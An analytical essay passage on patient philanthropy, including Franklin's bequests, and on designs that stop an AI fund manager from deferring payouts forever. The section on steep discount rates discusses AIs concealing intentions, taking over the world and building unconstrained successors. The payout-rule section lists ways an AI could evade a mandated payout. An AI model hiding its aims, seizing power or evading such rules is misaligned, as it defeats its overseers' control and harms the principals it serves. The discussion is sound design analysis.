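Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, starts from what the recipients would want. Suppose a donor invests $10 billion at 7% a year. After a century, the money will have grown to $8.68 trillion. If the donor instead gives it to poor people today and they invest it at the same return, they or their heirs will have the same amount. If they would rather buy food and medicine, that is presumably because they need those more. Bouchard asks whether the world's poorest people would want a foundation to take half of their wealth and invest it on their behalf for twenty years.

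Trammell replied that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would like. The recipients have authority over their own lives, but they may give too little weight to their great-grandchildren. His reply is weaker when spending now also helps later generations, as it does if a child survives, goes to school and has children.

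Bouchard also argues that saving a life may become much more expensive. At $5,500 for each life saved, $10 billion would save about 1.8 million people today. If poor countries grow as rich as the United States is now, saving a life there may cost $7.5 million in a century, and the $8.68 trillion would save only about 1.2 million. The price of saving a life would then have risen by about 7.5% a year, slightly faster than the fund. Bouchard admits that the result depends heavily on assumptions about growth. If the price rose only to $4 million, waiting would save more lives.

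Bouchard also warns that endlessly growing foundations would concentrate wealth and power, and expects governments to outlaw them if they grew as large as the projections imply. Trammell had considered many such risks and thought they probably don't outweigh his central argument, though they might. An AI with a rapidly growing fund would raise the same concern about power, whether or not its patience was ethically right.

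### Franklin's two hundred years

Benjamin Franklin set up the longest well-known experiment of this kind. When he died in 1790, he left £1,000 (then about $4,400) each to Boston and Philadelphia. The cities were to lend the money at 5% to young married craftsmen starting businesses. Franklin calculated that each fund would reach £131,000 after a hundred years. The city would then spend £100,000 on public works and leave the other £31,000 to grow for another century. He expected this to reach £4,061,000, which the city and state would divide.

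The funds survived but grew more slowly than Franklin had hoped. Fewer craftsmen wanted the loans over time, and some borrowers failed to repay. Boston used money from its fund's first century to help found a technical school. In 1990 Boston's fund held about $4.5 million and Philadelphia's about $2 million. At the exchange rate of Franklin's day, his forecast came to about $18 million for each city, so Boston reached about a quarter of it and Philadelphia about a ninth.

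Franklin's plan avoided endless deferral because he chose both payout dates himself, and the loans helped people while the money grew. Whether it beat giving everything away in 1790 depends on the discount rate. This comparison ignores inflation, the loans and the first century's payout. Boston's final sum was about a thousand times the original gift of $4,400. At a discount rate of 1% a year, that sum was worth about $615,000 in 1790. At 5%, it was worth about $260. The two choices are worth the same at about 3.5%.

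## Which other designs prevent endless deferral?

A designer could set a payout date for an AI, as Franklin did for his two funds. Other designs change how the AI scores benefits or remove its control over when to pay out. This section again uses Freeman's test case, with a $100 fund, a 20% return, a 10% discount rate and linear utility.

### A fixed end date

With a fixed horizon, Freeman's AI would spend everything on the last date it counts. Its principals would get $619 if the horizon were year 10, and about $910,000 if it were year 50.

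Somebody has to choose the date, and Lattimore and Hutter object that this requires knowing the agent's lifetime beforehand. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, which describes an ideal learning agent, explains that people seldom know it because how long they are willing to run a system often depends on how good its results are. An AI that delivers nothing before year 50 gives its principals no results to judge, so they might switch it off in year 5.

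*Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* also shows that even a distant deadline can prevent endless deferral. In its example, an agent earns holidays by working, and the length of a holiday is the square of the number of consecutive days worked. If the agent will exist for 110 days, it should work for the first 10 and rest for the other 100. Alternating two days of work with four days off would give it only about 73 days of rest. An agent with 10,100 days should work for 100 and then rest for 10,000. An agent with an endless life puts off the holiday forever.

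The AI's indifference to everything after the deadline is dangerous. On its last day, it would prefer a banquet worth 1,000 units that evening to medicine worth 10,000 units the following year. It would also borrow as much as it could if repayment were due after the deadline. A designer could avoid this by requiring the AI to spend by a certain date but having it still value what happens afterwards.

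The principals may also be tempted to extend the deadline. In year 50, one more year would add about $182,000 to the fund. If they extend it every year, the AI has a moving horizon and never pays.

### A cap on utility

Freeman's cap on each person's utility, such as 1023, can also end the waiting. Suppose the cap applies to a person's total lifetime benefits, and the AI has one principal. The $100 fund passes $1,023 in year 13, while a $1 fund would take about 38 years. After that, waiting adds no utility and discounting lowers the score by about 9% for each year of delay, so the AI spends. With 1,000 principals, it would wait until year 51, when the fund could bring all of them to the cap.

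Freeman wrote of a person's utility "in situation X", which could mean a moment or a whole future. If it means a moment, so that each person can gain up to 1,023 units every year, the AI's best plan is different. The AI values a dollar more the later it spends it, so it provides for the most distant years first and works back towards the present. Paying $1,023 a year forever requires a fund of $6,138, because the $5,115 left after the first payment grows back to $6,138 within a year. With one principal, the AI pays nothing before year 22, about $406 in that year, and the full $1,023 every year from then on.

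The cap fails if the AI applies it after discounting. Year 27 is the first year in which spending the whole fund would have a discounted score above 1,023. With the cap, that year and every later one would score exactly 1,023, so the AI would have no reason to prefer year 27 to year 1,000.

Even a cap on each person's utility that works gives a good life and a far better one the same value if both reach the maximum. It also doesn't limit total utility if the AI can keep adding people.

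### A bound on total reward

The "horizon-free scheme" that Freeman mentioned comes from *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006). Legg and Hutter wanted a single test that could score any agent by the rewards it earns in many environments. They compare an agent that guesses at random with one that is wrong for 100 rounds and then right for 4,900. After 100 rounds the random guesser leads about 50 to 0, but after 5,000 it trails about 2,500 to 4,900. Which agent is better depends on how much weight the test gives early rewards.

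A discount rate would settle the question, but the tester would have to choose it. *Universal Intelligence* (2007) adds that for every horizon there is some task that needs a longer one. If each step of delay reduces a reward's weight by 5%, a reward of 0.7 a hundred steps away counts for only about 0.004.

Legg and Hutter instead give all rewards full weight and allow only environments whose total reward can never exceed 1. Any preference for early benefits must then be built into the rewards. Freeman's fund can produce unlimited utility, so a designer would first have to convert its benefits into rewards with a bounded total.

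A bound on the total reward would not be enough to make the AI stop, because every plan could have a finite value without any plan being the best. Suppose the AI receives a single reward of 1 − 1/(t + 1) for stopping in year t. The total never exceeds 1, but stopping later always earns more, so an AI that doesn't discount waits forever, like Hutter's lazy immortal agent.

For agents that do not discount, Lattimore and Hutter also require the expected value of the remaining rewards to approach zero over time. The stopping example meets this condition when each plan is considered separately, because an agent gains nothing more after it stops, and one that never stops gains nothing at all. To rule out the example, the condition must apply to the best value still available, which stays close to 1 for as long as the agent waits.

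A designer could meet the stronger condition by limiting the reward for the first year's benefits to 1/2, the second year's to 1/4, and so on. An AI that could reach the limit every year would then lose reward by skipping a year. But limits that halve every year amount to a steep discount rate.

Legg and Hutter also answer the objection that rewards in the universe need not stay within a bound. They argue that the universe contains no rewards. Strictly speaking, a separate goal system interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent, and the bound belongs in that system. This helps the designer of an AI, who writes the goal system, but not a tester who draws environments from all possible programs. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) notes that there is no practical way to know whether a program's rewards will stay within the bound, and uses trials of fixed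 length instead. *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) still leaves discounting to the environments, and mentions one in which the rewards alternate between 1 and −1 forever and have no defined total.

### A steep discount rate

A discount rate above the return, such as 25% a year, also prevents endless deferral, because Freeman's AI then spends everything on the first day.

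Writers on LessWrong have proposed much steeper discount rates for a different purpose, to stop an experimental AI from working towards a distant seizure of power. Their usual example is an AI whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. One writer suggested halving the weight on utility as often as every second. Taking over the world might multiply the AI's output by 10^30, which is about 2^100, so at that rate a takeover that took more than 100 seconds would not be worth the delay. The writer wanted finished systems to discount roughly as people do.

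Another proposal reduces the weight on future paperclips by 35% each hour and offers the AI ten paperclips now if it misbehaves. An AI that hides its intentions might turn the Earth into 6 × 10^27 paperclips a week later. At this discount rate, those paperclips are worth about 0.0002 of a paperclip now, so the AI takes the ten and reveals its intentions. At such high rates, the result depends on how the discount is calculated. Dividing the weight by 1.35 each hour instead would make the later paperclips worth about 760,000 now, and the AI would keep hiding its intentions.

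Commenters objected that an AI this impatient ignores the harm it does. It might throw a brick because it wanted to, without caring that the brick would hit somebody two seconds later. It would also accept a plan that made a few paperclips now and destroyed the universe tomorrow. Milder rates have the same fault on a longer timescale. At 25% a year, one unit of benefit today outweighs a harm of 800 units in thirty years. The AI would also use up its capital and turn down an investment returning 24% a year.

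A steep discount rate also doesn't reliably prevent long plans. If starting one requires no sacrifice, the AI has no reason not to. If it builds a successor, it cares only about what the successor does in the first few minutes, and it has no reason to make the successor equally impatient. One commenter thought the proposal would be safer if the AI had to choose between gaining power and making paperclips, and if its power grew more slowly than the discount rate, which is the reverse of Freeman's condition.

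Some readers of the first proposal expected a capable AI to treat its impatience as a defect and remove it. The proposer replied that the discount rate is part of what the AI wants, so becoming more patient would sacrifice the immediate results it values. This holds for a constant discount rate but not for hyperbolic discounting, which gives the AI a reason to change its later preferences.

In an older discussion, a participant favoured steep discount rates because patient agents would otherwise determine almost the entire future and be hard to control through trade. A critic answered that the AI would soon hold all the resources, leaving people with nothing to bargain with. The participant expected an impatient AI to spend its resources instead of investing them, but it would do so only while the return on investment stayed below its discount rate. If a boom raised the return to 30%, an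 AI with a discount rate of 25% would stop spending and start to save. A rate of 100% would guard against this, but it would halve the weight of every benefit and harm with each year of delay.

### Average reward

Some reinforcement learning researchers would replace discounting with the average reward per step over an endless future, mostly for continuing tasks, which have no natural end. *Discounted Reinforcement Learning Is Not an Optimization Problem* (2019) argues that if an agent can represent only some policies, the usual discounted method does not define a best one among them. It adds that common algorithms find different policies depending on the discount factor. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) objects that discounting puts short-term gains ahead of long-term performance. *Relating Reinforcement Learning to Dynamic Programming-Based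 Planning* (2026) gives an example with six positions in a row and a goal at one end, in which the best discounted plan can miss the goal even though the agent could have reached it.

These critics mostly want agents to be more patient, but this AI already waits too long. Hutter points out that no finite number of early rewards affects an average over an infinite future. Suppose that the AI's investments can't grow beyond $1 million, and that it must pay out the yearly income of $200,000 or lose it. The $100 fund reaches this limit in year 51. The AI's long-run average is $200,000 a year whether it starts paying then or in year 10,000. In Freeman's original case, where the fund can grow without limit, many plans have an infinite average, so the AI cannot rank them against each other.

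Hutter also proves that average and discounted value agree in the long run if rewards are bounded, the weights on them never rise over time, and both values converge. Both values do not always converge. If rewards alternate between 1 and 0, the average converges to one half, but with a constant discount rate the discounted value of the future keeps switching between two numbers. The theorem concerns discounted value calculated from later and later dates, so the agreement gives no reason to start delivering benefits sooner.

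One compromise is to keep the discount rate but subtract the average reward from each reward. *Reward Centering* (2024) reports that this can make discounted methods perform significantly better. But the subtraction would not change what Freeman's AI does, because subtracting the same amount every year lowers every plan's score equally.

A stricter version of the average-reward approach can set a date for spending a fund. Yu and Heidt (2026), in *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs*, study agents whose decisions may be irreversible, like a robot that goes down a slope too steep to climb back up. Spending a whole fund is also irreversible. Their basic algorithm finds a policy with the best long-run average reward, but that policy may perform poorly before it reaches the average. Another of their algorithms aims for *bias optimality*, which means choosing, among the policies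 with the best average, the one that collects the most reward before settling into it.

Under this test, the AI with the $1 million limit would start paying in about year 51, because each further year of delay would permanently lose $200,000. If it could save the unpaid income and pay it later, the total would be the same, so it would again have no reason to pay sooner. Yu and Heidt's guarantees also require a finite number of possible situations, so they don't cover a fund that grows without limit.

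### A payout rule

A designer can keep the utility function unchanged and require the AI to pay out a minimum amount each year. American law requires this of private foundations. According to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*, the minimum is generally 5% of a net asset value, which is the market value of the assets a foundation doesn't use directly for its charitable purpose minus any debt it took on to acquire them. A 1976 law introduced a fixed percentage, according to the amendment notes on CustomsMobile.

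The law enforces the minimum with two taxes. Under the U.S. Code's *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), a foundation has until the end of the following tax year to distribute the required amount, and then owes 30% of whatever is left. A second tax, in *United States Code · Title 26*, takes 100% of anything still undistributed when the taxable period closes. The second tax would matter for Freeman's AI because a single 30% charge would cancel only about four years of discounted growth, so the AI might pay it and keep waiting.

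If the AI pays 5% of the fund at the start of each year, its principals get $5 immediately, about $18.50 after ten years and about $3,500 after fifty. The fund still grows by 14% a year and holds about $70,000 after fifty years, compared with $910,000 if the AI had paid nothing.

The AI would pay only the minimum, because it still gains by keeping the rest. With a 5% minimum, its score isn't finite, since the payments grow faster than it discounts them. With a minimum above one twelfth of the fund (about 8.3%), the score is finite and paying the minimum is the best plan.

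A fixed percentage suits some returns better than others. If the return fell to 2%, paying 5% a year would use up half the fund in about 22 years. The designer could tie the percentage to the return, but would then have to keep the AI from influencing how the return is measured.

The larger difficulty is that the AI's utility function still favors saving, which gives it a reason to evade the payout rule. It could grant money to a second fund that kept saving, or hold its investments as property that it claimed to use for its purpose. It could also spend the 5% on projects that would help nobody for decades. Bloomberg Tax mentions several restrictions on what counts as a payout, and a designer would need similar ones. Someone other than the AI would also have to control the account and decide whether a payment had reached the principals.

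The table compares the designs for a $100 fund with one principal.

| Design | When the AI pays | Main cost or weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed horizon of 50 years | About $910,000 in year 50 | It ignores everything that happens afterwards |
| Cap of 1,023 units over a lifetime | $1,023 in year 13 | The wait grows with the number of people |
| Cap of 1,023 units a year | From year 22, reaching $1,023 a year in year 23 | It gives no value to anything above the cap |
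| Bounded total reward, no discounting | Possibly never | A later reward can still always be better |
| Discount rate of 25% | $100 on the first day | It uses up the capital and neglects later harm |
| Average reward | No particular date | Any finite delay costs it nothing |
| Minimum payout of 5% a year | $5 on the first day, then 14% more each year | It has a constant incentive to evade the rule |
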